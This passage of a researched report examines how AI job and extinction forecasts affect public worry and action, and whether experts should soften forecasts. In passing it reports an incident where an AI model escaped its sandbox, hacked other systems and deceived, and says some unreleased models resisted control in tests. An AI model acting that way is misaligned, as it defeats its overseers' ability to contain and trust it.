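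Smaller amounts of exposure have had less consistent effects. *Paper Summary* describes an early set of ten surveys in which 500 Americans and Dutch people saw media items about extinction risk. Between 26% and 64% of them raised their estimate of the risk, depending on the item. These percentages include any increase, however small, and some people will give a higher number by chance when asked again.

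AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of informal polls on arguments for AI risk. The results confused the organisers. PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, reports that people who also read counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by only 1.3% on average. The answers also depended on whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons.

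### Fear without a forecast

The most direct evidence that AI messages can frighten people comes from an experiment that used stories rather than forecasts. In *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, researchers randomly chose which of 314 people saw stories in which AI had control over humans. The stories raised anxiety about AI replacing people's jobs. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. In a second study, of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as controlling humans were also more anxious about their jobs, but the study was observational, so the anxiety could have come first.

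The stories produced fear about jobs by depicting a loss of control, which fits Slovic's finding that people dread hazards they cannot control. This suggests that a journalist could make a job forecast more frightening by illustrating it with a rebellious robot, without changing the numbers.

None of these experiments can show whether worry about AI is proportionate to the risk. To test that, researchers would have to give different groups different probabilities of the same harm and see whether worry rose with the probability. Menon and Zhang came closest by varying the predicted date. Nearer dates did not increase worry, but readers who disbelieved them had no reason to worry more.

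Fear may also be a poor predictor of policy support. In an Oxford master's dissertation based on 1,200 Americans, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fear and a credible message did the most to raise perceptions of risk. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on telling people that regulation could work, although fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement came with a promise to protect workers, while Menon and Zhang's forecasts apparently came with no remedy. This may be one reason only Battiston and colleagues found a rise in demand for action.

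### Which warning wins a contest?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked a different question, namely which warnings people find most compelling. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction, with three on each theme. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. On average, then, each person saw each message about three times:

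15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test compared messages only with each other, so the ranking could have looked the same if all 18 had moved people strongly or if none had moved them at all. It had no control group and did not ask about beliefs before and after, so it cannot show whether any message changed anyone's mind. The results also depend on which messages were chosen, because each theme had only three. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's result.

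The researchers are campaigners who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and they state that they want to mobilise the public in support of AI regulation. That explains why they measured which message would move people to act rather than which one left them better informed, but it doesn't invalidate the ranking. They argue that extinction ranked poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced, but the message test did not examine any of these explanations. The newcomers at Harvard did not recoil from a message about death, though people who would have recoiled probably did not attend.

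In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in how long people spent with the message. Menon and Zhang's participants read a short description with a date in it, while the Harvard audience listened to an hour of argument. But the longer sessions also had weaker designs. Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues in their Doomsday condition, compared the same people before and after the message, with no control group. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming message can guess what the researchers expect, so the larger shifts may come partly from the method.

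Prior beliefs also matter. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Only 11% of the control group described AI's effect on work optimistically. Most people therefore already believe what they hear in a warning about jobs, whereas many have not yet settled on a view about extinction.

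Credibility could explain why similar warnings persuade one audience but not another. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 that recorded people's reactions to a script in favor of AI safety rules. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

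For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' predictions with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. People who had seen catastrophic risk as far-fetched now found it plausible, and many were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds and reports no numbers, so the incident may not explain all of the change. Still, it makes sense that people who distrust AI executives would learn more from what an AI system did than from what an executive predicted.

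The July participants supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The groups were small, but this is further evidence that worry and policy support can vary independently.

Evidence about a person's own work may also be more persuasive than a general forecast. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

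These findings are harder to apply now because Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues collected their main data in 2024. Since then, more Americans have come to expect job losses, and many forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier. A near date might therefore worry people more today because it is easier to believe, or less because they have already heard it.

Nobody seems to have repeated Menon and Zhang's experiment since. A Cornell University trial registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* received ethical approval in June 2026 and is meant to survey 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. Its results are not yet public. With groups of that size, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. If a forecast's effect on worry is as small as it seems to have been in 2024, the trial will probably miss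 it.

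## What do people do after hearing a worrying forecast?

A worried person might retrain, join a union, stop reading the news or carry on as before. In the early 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when to expect each kind of response. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. The theory covers fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and usually recommend a way to avoid it.

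*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains that people who hear a warning first judge how severe the harm is and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they judge whether a protective action works (response efficacy) and whether they can take it (self-efficacy). They try to control the danger if they see a workable remedy. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or turning against the message.

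The model also predicts a critical point at which the threat seems too great for the remedy. Suppose a translator hears that AI may take some of her work, so she plans to learn to edit machine translations. A later forecast convinces her that AI will soon do the editing too. Because she is more afraid and has no better remedy, the model predicts that she will drop the plan and stop thinking about the threat.

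### Do warnings backfire without a remedy?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined experiments from 127 papers, with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The average was 0.43 when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, compared with 0.21 when it didn't.

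The gap fits Witte's claim that efficacy matters. But her model also predicts that frightening messages without a remedy will fail or backfire, and on average those messages still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, audience or recommended action for which fear appeals reliably made things worse. They also found almost no difference in effect between moderate and high levels of fear, but that comparison used only 21 samples and could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

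This evidence doesn't quite refute Witte's model, in which people fall back on their prior beliefs when a message gives no advice. Smokers who see a frightening advert already know that they can quit, but a call-centre worker who reads about AI may have no remedy in mind. Also, messages with and without efficacy statements were mostly tested in different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

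In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) analysed 158 comparisons. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). Only one paper had varied that kind of encouragement by itself, so it may help more than these figures suggest. For now, though, a true statement such as "graduates of this course found jobs" looks more useful than "you can do this".

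Most of these experiments were about health, and many measured what people thought or intended. Only one of the 54 articles in the review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between those who saw a fear appeal and those who saw the same information without one. Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics argue that they trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

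### What workers do with a forecast about their jobs

People who fear automation say they are more likely to retrain, but the fear may not be the cause. Golin and Rauh (2022) tested this in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* by surveying 4,284 people in the US labour force. On average, respondents gave themselves a 35% chance of losing their job to automation within ten years. The researchers then gave half of them a figure for the risk in their own occupation. The figure was the average fear that workers in that occupation had reported in 2020, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a study by Oxford economists.

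The figure did not change people's intentions to retrain or switch occupations. People who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought became more likely to say they would join a union, and they wanted more redistribution. Workers whose own estimates were 50 to 100 percentage points below the figure raised their preferred tax rate by 4 points and roughly doubled their preferred universal basic income. People who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought also became less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election.

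Gallup has followed the same US workers over several years. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that these workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job at times when they thought technology was likely to eliminate theirs. They were also less engaged and more burnt out at those times. Comparing each worker with herself rules out fixed differences such as personality, but a bad year at work could still make someone both more fearful and keener to leave.

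Workers' fears may be too high. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report that US workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. They found no statistically significant effect of the technology on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations, and concluded that the fears are not borne out. That conclusion is premature, because they first asked all workers the question in March 2026 and the two years run until 2028.

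A comparison with another survey gives a better reason for doubt. In 2024, workers told the New York Fed that they had a 13% chance of losing their job for *any* reason within a year. Over two years, that comes to:

1 − (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 24%

If both answers were right, AI would account for about four-fifths of the job loss workers expect. Fear may have risen sharply between the surveys, but people may also give inflated percentages when a question names a single alarming cause.

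Workers who used AI more were more afraid, with fear 3.2 percentage points higher for ten extra hours of use a week, even among people in similar occupations. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by using it. Frightened workers may also use it more to keep up, which would be a sensible way to control the danger.

### Managers and voters

Managers who hear a forecast can change other people's jobs. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the control gave general facts about AI companies.

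The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video also lowered the number of staff they planned to have by 0.2 standard deviations, mainly in the United States.

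A forecast of displacement could therefore change how quickly displacement happens. Managers who put off adopting AI would slow it, while managers who hire fewer people would bring some of the job losses forward, mostly hurting job applicants. Merritt and colleagues measured the managers' intentions minutes after the video, so the managers may have gone back to their old plans the following week.

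Belief in AI job losses may also affect politics. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports research by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a 2021 survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy. The researchers also ran experiments in Britain and the United States, with about 1,200 people in each country. Participants who imagined a future in which AI destroyed more jobs than it created expressed less trust in democratic institutions, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who imagined the reverse.

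ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large", but the experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, so the hopeful scenario may have raised trust and widened the gap. The article's opening example, a reader who stops voting in local elections, is a thought experiment, not a finding. Still, the result fits Golin and Rauh's finding about voting. Together, the two results suggest that bad news makes people want more from government but less inclined to take part in choosing it.

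### Leaving a career early

On 6 November 2026 the Guardian described Americans who had left white-collar careers because they expected AI to take over much of the work. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) retells several of the stories. A software engineer joined a police department, and a woman who had spent nearly a decade in public relations decided to study comparative literature. Neither had lost a job. They also had other reasons to leave, such as burnout and work that was no longer fun, so it is hard to tell how much the forecasts influenced them.

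Nobody knows how many people have done the same, and the Guardian presented its interviews as individual stories. The closest thing to a measurement is a late-2025 FlexJobs survey of more than 3,000 white-collar professionals in North America, in which over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade. Considering a move is much easier than making one, so the survey is weak evidence of how many will. Official projections gave the engineer no reason to hurry. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for software developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, though that projection could be wrong too.

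Students may also be reacting. In autumn 2025 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, found that undergraduate enrolment was falling at 62% of the departments it surveyed. Fear of AI and weak hiring by technology firms are both possible reasons, and we can't separate their effects using enrolment figures alone.

The best-known test of career advice based on an AI forecast comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a study published in 2019. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because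 of anxiety about AI. That group was small, and the survey recorded only what students said they would do.

Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

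Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists wrongly assumed that AI would replace them because it could do much of their work. Reading scans is a large part of the job, but radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and the number of scans kept growing. A student who followed his advice gave up a career that has so far been secure and well paid. But someone who qualified in 2022 may work until the 2050s, so the direction of his forecast could still matter to her. One premature forecast also doesn't show that today's are premature, since most forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

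### One worker's choice

Acting too early and acting too late both cost money, and the better choice depends on how likely the job loss is. Suppose a call-centre worker earns $40,000 a year and is thinking about the next five years. All the costs here are invented:

- If she leaves now to retrain full-time, she loses $30,000 in fees and pay.
- If she waits and AI takes her job, she loses $80,000 through unemployment, lower wages and late retraining.
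- If she takes an evening course while keeping her job, she pays $4,000. Losing the job would then cost her only $50,000, because she would find other work sooner.

If p is the chance that AI takes her job, the expected costs are:

Wait: p × $80,000

Evening course: $4,000 + p × $50,000

Leave now: $30,000

| Chance of losing the job | Wait | Evening course | Leave now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **$4,000** | $6,500 | $30,000 |
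| 20% | $16,000 | **$14,000** | $30,000 |
| 35% | $28,000 | **$21,500** | $30,000 |
| 60% | $48,000 | $34,000 | **$30,000** |

With these costs, waiting is cheapest below about 13%, leaving is cheapest above 52%, and the evening course is cheapest in between. A forecaster who says 15% and one who says 50% disagree a great deal, but they should give her the same advice, so she doesn't need to know which of them is right.

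The calculation for leaving also assumes that her new career is safe. If she has a 20% chance of losing that job to AI too, and losing it would also cost her $80,000, leaving costs $46,000 on average. Leaving is then cheaper than the evening course only if she has more than an 84% chance of losing her present job. The police officer and the literature student both needed a forecast for the career they were entering as well as for the one they left.

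Averages leave out some things that matter to her. If she has no savings, an $80,000 loss could mean losing her home, which is a reason to act at a lower probability. But waiting has an advantage, because a resignation is hard to take back and she will learn more each year. If her employer starts testing AI software, she can raise her estimate and leave then.

She should also not set p to her job's exposure score or to the share of call-centre jobs that economists expect to be lost, since neither is her own chance of dismissal.

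### Which precautions work?

Retraining has a mixed record. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that the average effect on employment was close to zero in the first year but grew two or three years after the programme ended. Slow returns are a reason to start retraining before losing a job, if the course is cheap enough.

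The type of course matters too. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in randomised trials, US programmes that train people for particular industries and work closely with employers raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. The programmes screened their applicants, so the gains may not extend to everybody. The trials came before today's AI, and a course can lose its value if AI becomes able to do the new job too.

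Looking for a job while still employed seems to help. Jason Faberman and colleagues found in 2022 that employed Americans were about three times as effective as unemployed people at turning search effort into job offers, and got better offers. Employers may prefer the kind of people who already have jobs, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. Savings are useful whatever causes a job loss, so they are the precaution that depends least on any AI forecast.

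Employers can address the fear itself. In Gallup's data, workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing were six or seven percentage points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology. But a caring employer doesn't make a job safer, and if the fear was justified, reassurance could lead a worker to skip retraining.

### Extinction risk has no evening course

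A householder can test for radon whether or not the neighbours do, but nobody can reduce their own risk of extinction separately from everyone else's. Response efficacy therefore depends on whether a law or treaty would work, and self-efficacy on whether one person's vote, letter or donation would help bring it about, both of which a reader could reasonably doubt.

Fear appeals may be weaker for shared problems. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for all topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitudes, found 0.24 for a similar category. The 0.06 and 0.24 estimates each come from about a dozen comparisons, none of them about AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects for one-off actions (0.43) than for repeated ones (0.21), so a campaigner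 might do better to ask people to contact their representative before a particular vote than to ask them to become activists.

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for extinction risk. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power plants, in which only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about prevention and the effects of radioactivity.

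Witte's model fits shared dangers badly in one respect. She classed angry protests by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear, like denial and avoidance. But residents cannot make a reactor safe themselves, and protesting may be their best way of getting somebody else to do it. A researcher who applied her categories to AI could count a march for regulation as evidence that a message had failed.

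A communicator could follow an extinction forecast with an explanation of what governments are considering, who decides and how readers can take part. Experts disagree about whether such measures would work, so an accurate description of one would be something like "supporters think this rule would reduce the risk, and critics doubt that other countries would follow it". Nobody has tested whether a description this qualified moves people to act.

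## Should experts ever soften a forecast to reassure people?

An expert who expects a forecast to frighten people may be tempted to soften it by lowering the number, leaving out the worst outcomes or sounding more confident than she is. Doctors used to withhold bad news in a similar way. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, recalls a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in 1977, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients.

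That reversal doesn't settle the question for AI, because nothing can yet confirm a 14% chance of rapid AI progress the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer.

### What experts owe their listeners

Supporters of full disclosure think people have a right to decide for themselves how to respond to a risk, and need the expert's honest view to do it. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, experts owe decision-makers a candid account of what they do and don't know. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, list five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and clarity about how uncertain the conclusions are. They think scientists may trade some of these against each other, but treat honesty as essential to science.

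Their main example is an unintended reassurance. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future speedup in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet estimate it. A reader who missed that omission would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

Supporters of full disclosure also argue that softening a forecast to reassure people backfires when they find out. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that people begin to lose trust once they suspect that somebody is withholding information "for their own good".

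The philosopher Stephen John defends something closer to protective restraint. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, sincere or honest. Figdor (2023) summarises and disputes his reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. On John's account, lay people can't check scientific claims, so they rely on a belief that scientific institutions let only well-supported claims through. Many also have an idealised picture of how science works, so when they see scientists being stubborn and quarrelling, they may wrongly conclude that the institutions are failing.

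John's example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails, one of which mentioned a trick to "hide the decline". Investigators found no fraud, but the emails gave sceptics a reason to reject sound findings. John therefore thinks scientists should choose words that will lead an audience to accurate beliefs, even if that means hiding some uncertainty. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading. He still treats honesty as the default and forbids "wishful speaking", which roughly means saying something because it would do good rather than because the evidence supports it.

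Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance and knows her audience tends to hear "5%" as about 15%. If she says "2%", they may end up believing something close to 5%. On John's view, giving the false number could be better.

Campaigners face a different temptation, to talk about whichever harm moves people most. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked jobs and children above extinction, want laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They argue that campaigners should begin with harms people can picture, because politicians respond to issues that voters rank highly, and voters rank AI low. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", citing the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that publicity about a teenager's suicide after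 conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more common than they are.

Even if every story in a campaign like this were true, the audience could still get the odds wrong. Leading with jobs is honest if the campaigner worries about jobs, but it becomes a problem when the law she wants deals with something else. A voter who wants to protect children from chatbots, for example, has not agreed to limits on training the largest models. One check is whether her supporters would still back the law if they knew her main reason for it.

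### How often do people panic?

Officials who hold back bad news often say they want to prevent panic. In 2002 the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed about 50 years of disaster research and concluded that people in danger rarely panic. They are usually frightened, but they keep thinking and help each other. One of the best-studied cases is a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. Norris Johnson studied police interviews with survivors and found that most had stayed orderly and looked after the people they were with.

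Officials' fear of public panic can do more damage than panic itself. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news reports exaggerated the looting and violence. Kathleen Tierney and colleagues described in 2006 how, three days after the storm, the mayor and the state governor moved emergency workers from saving lives to arresting looters. Clarke and Caron Chess later called such reactions by people in authority "elite panic".

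People can overreact to a warning even when they are calm. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people within 15 miles left, though the advice did not cover most of them. Full disclosure is harder to defend in the case of bank runs, because a warning can help cause the harm. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and customers queued to take their money out. Officials told them the bank was solvent, but the queues continued until the government guaranteed their deposits three days later.

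An AI forecast presents no immediate danger to flee, so overreactions are likely to be slower, such as leaving a good career or cutting back on hiring. Disaster research offers little evidence about these reactions because it covers emergencies that last hours or days. But it does remove one excuse for softening an AI forecast, that the public would panic.

### The glass of wine in L'Aquila

By early 2009, months of small tremors had unsettled people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming them with earthquake predictions based on radon, a method most seismologists reject. On 31 March, the day after the strongest tremor so far, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought a panel of risk experts to the city. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had told a local official, in a phone call that police recorded, that the meeting was a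 media operation to calm people.

Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview before the meeting. He said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong. Each step of one in magnitude multiplies the energy released by about 32, so matching a magnitude-6.3 earthquake would take thousands of magnitude-4 tremors:

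10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 4)) ≈ 2,800

At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi was more careful, calling a large earthquake unlikely but saying nobody could rule it out. Residents mostly heard the television version of the message.

The magnitude-6.3 earthquake struck at 3:30 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Some families in the area customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives of the dead testified that people who would normally have gone outside that night had stayed in bed because of the reassurance.

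In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted them for a careless assessment of the risk and for misleading the public, though headlines around the world wrongly said that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

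The courts upheld only the conviction of the official who had gone on television. But they were judging criminal guilt, and a statement can be bad communication without being a crime. The reassurance was bad communication even by John's standard, because it left people with a false belief.

Experts could have given the public an accurate message. An international commission that the Italian government set up after the earthquake noted that a swarm of tremors can greatly raise the chance of a large one, though that chance usually stays below 1% on any given day. Residents who knew this could have kept to their custom. Most swarms end quietly, so people who heeded the honest message would usually have spent a few uncomfortable nights for nothing, but that is a small burden compared with the harm they could avoid when a large earthquake does follow.

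### What openness cost, and what it bought

L'Aquila is a single case, and we can't know how the same people would have reacted to a franker message. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested frankness directly in experiments with messages about Covid vaccines, published in 2021. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some read a vague, reassuring message, while others read an open one that disclosed either favourable or unfavourable facts.

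People who read the unfavourable facts were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more attractive.

John could fairly reply that refusing a good vaccine causes deaths now, while the benefits of trust come later and are of unknown size. But his case for restraint depends on the restrained message working, and here vagueness reduced trust without increasing acceptance.

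*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, and proposes to solve this problem by teaching people that science is fallible. This seems to contradict Petersen's result, but the two claims use different comparisons. Scientists with good news may well be trusted more than scientists with bad news. An expert with bad news, however, can only choose between saying so and being vague, and Petersen and colleagues tested that choice.

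In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people similarly reported that what scientists and politicians said about Covid had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and 61% felt key information was missing. People are not always right about what changed their minds, and some may have chosen a reason that sounded respectable.

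With AI, the nearest equivalent to accepting a vaccine is being willing to use AI or support its development. A company that sells AI therefore has much more to lose by disclosing unfavourable facts than an independent forecaster, who would also benefit more from the extra trust.

### Leading people to an answer nobody has

Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, argues that telling the public something false can sometimes be justified if it helps them learn. In the 1980s scientists found that the ozone layer above Antarctica had become much thinner. They came to call the thin area a "hole", and a satellite picture used colour to give it a sharp edge that it did not have. The public still learned something true and urgent from the picture. Lepoutre would allow such falsehoods only when the matter is complex and pressing, the public knows little about it, other communicators are spreading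 confusion, and people will learn more from the falsehood than they lose by it.

AI risk arguably meets the conditions about complexity, urgency and confusion, but the confusion condition is a problem because nobody knows the true chance that AI will cause extinction. Informed forecasters have put it at both 20% and 0.12%, whereas the scientists who drew the ozone hole knew that the ozone was disappearing. An expert who adjusts her number to lead listeners to the "right" belief is therefore leading them to her own opinion.

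Hiding disagreement can also mislead the public. Lepoutre defends climate panels whose dissenting members stay quiet so that the panel can speak with one voice, because strong evidence supports the panel's view. A panel on the risk of human extinction from AI that did this would be claiming a consensus that doesn't exist.

Moore points out that well-leading also requires secrecy, since it stops working once the expert admits to it, and that it works only on people who already trust the expert. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI, because many Americans distrust AI company leaders and rival experts argue in public. Figdor's main objection to John is that scientists face this kind of competition, so a reader who catches one shading the truth can turn to another source.

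Secretly softening some forecasts could also make people misread the accurate ones. If listeners learn that forecasters say "2%" when they mean 5%, they will start to adjust every figure upwards.

John is right that people can misread openness. Someone who reads a forecaster's unedited emails, for example, might well draw the wrong conclusion. But Moore argues that most people don't judge experts alone. They rely on go-betweens who have looked more closely, such as journalists, parliamentary inquiries or, in the early years of AIDS, activists who learned enough to challenge how doctors ran drug trials. A forecaster can therefore publish her full data and reasoning for the go-betweens to examine, and give the public a short summary that agrees with the full version.

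### Forecasts from people who sell AI

Experts should change a forecast only when the evidence changes, even if reassuring people may make sense as marketing. AI companies have commercial reasons both to alarm people and to calm them, because a frightening forecast makes the product sound powerful and a soothing one helps with voters and regulators. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent much of the past year interviewing people in the industry, argues in Qureshi (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, that the leading companies spent five years stressing risk to recruit staff and investors, so any reassurance now looks like "flip-flopping". The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in Precariat Musings' *AI's permanent underclass problem* (2026), thought in May that it made sense for industry leaders to change their sales pitch and tell people they would still have jobs.

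Sun also found a gap between what insiders say in private and what they tell the public. Her *New York Times* essay of 30 April 2026, as reproduced in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026), opens with the claim that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed". She asked researchers at the leading companies, off the record, what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, and almost all of them had no advice. She told 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of her contacts in the industry expected mass job displacement within a few years, and that it was not unusual for a researcher to see a 10% chance of AI killing everybody.

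These conversations were with friends, acquaintances and strangers, so they don't show how common the views are. Sun describes talk of a "permanent underclass" as partly an edgy joke, and in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* she writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect such an extreme outcome. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of labour markets, so their private opinions are better evidence of whether a company's public statements are sincere than of what will happen to jobs.

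The public message is not always calm, either. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs was gloomier than most. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, has suggested limiting job losses by building AI that helps workers rather than replacing them. Sun replies that the same image software can help a senior designer and make a junior one unnecessary, and that OpenAI does not control which happens.

On safety, private and public warnings differ more in detail than in tone. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The companies' leaders had already spoken publicly about the danger. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal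 for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Even so, someone who read only the public statements would have learned that the leaders were concerned, but not that models were resisting control in tests. A company can have good reasons to keep details secret, such as when they would help an attacker, but it has less excuse for withholding its staff's overall estimate of the risk. If an outside body chose the questions for an anonymous staff survey and published the answers, the public would learn more than it does from leaks or press statements.

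### A small chance of a very large harm

An expert who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may feel that mentioning it would only upset people. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anybody can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. The day before the launch, they argued against it for hours. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected.

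NASA's management had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while NASA's own engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Over 100 launches, the chance of at least one loss would be:

Management: 1 − 0.99999^100 ≈ 0.1%

Engineers: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

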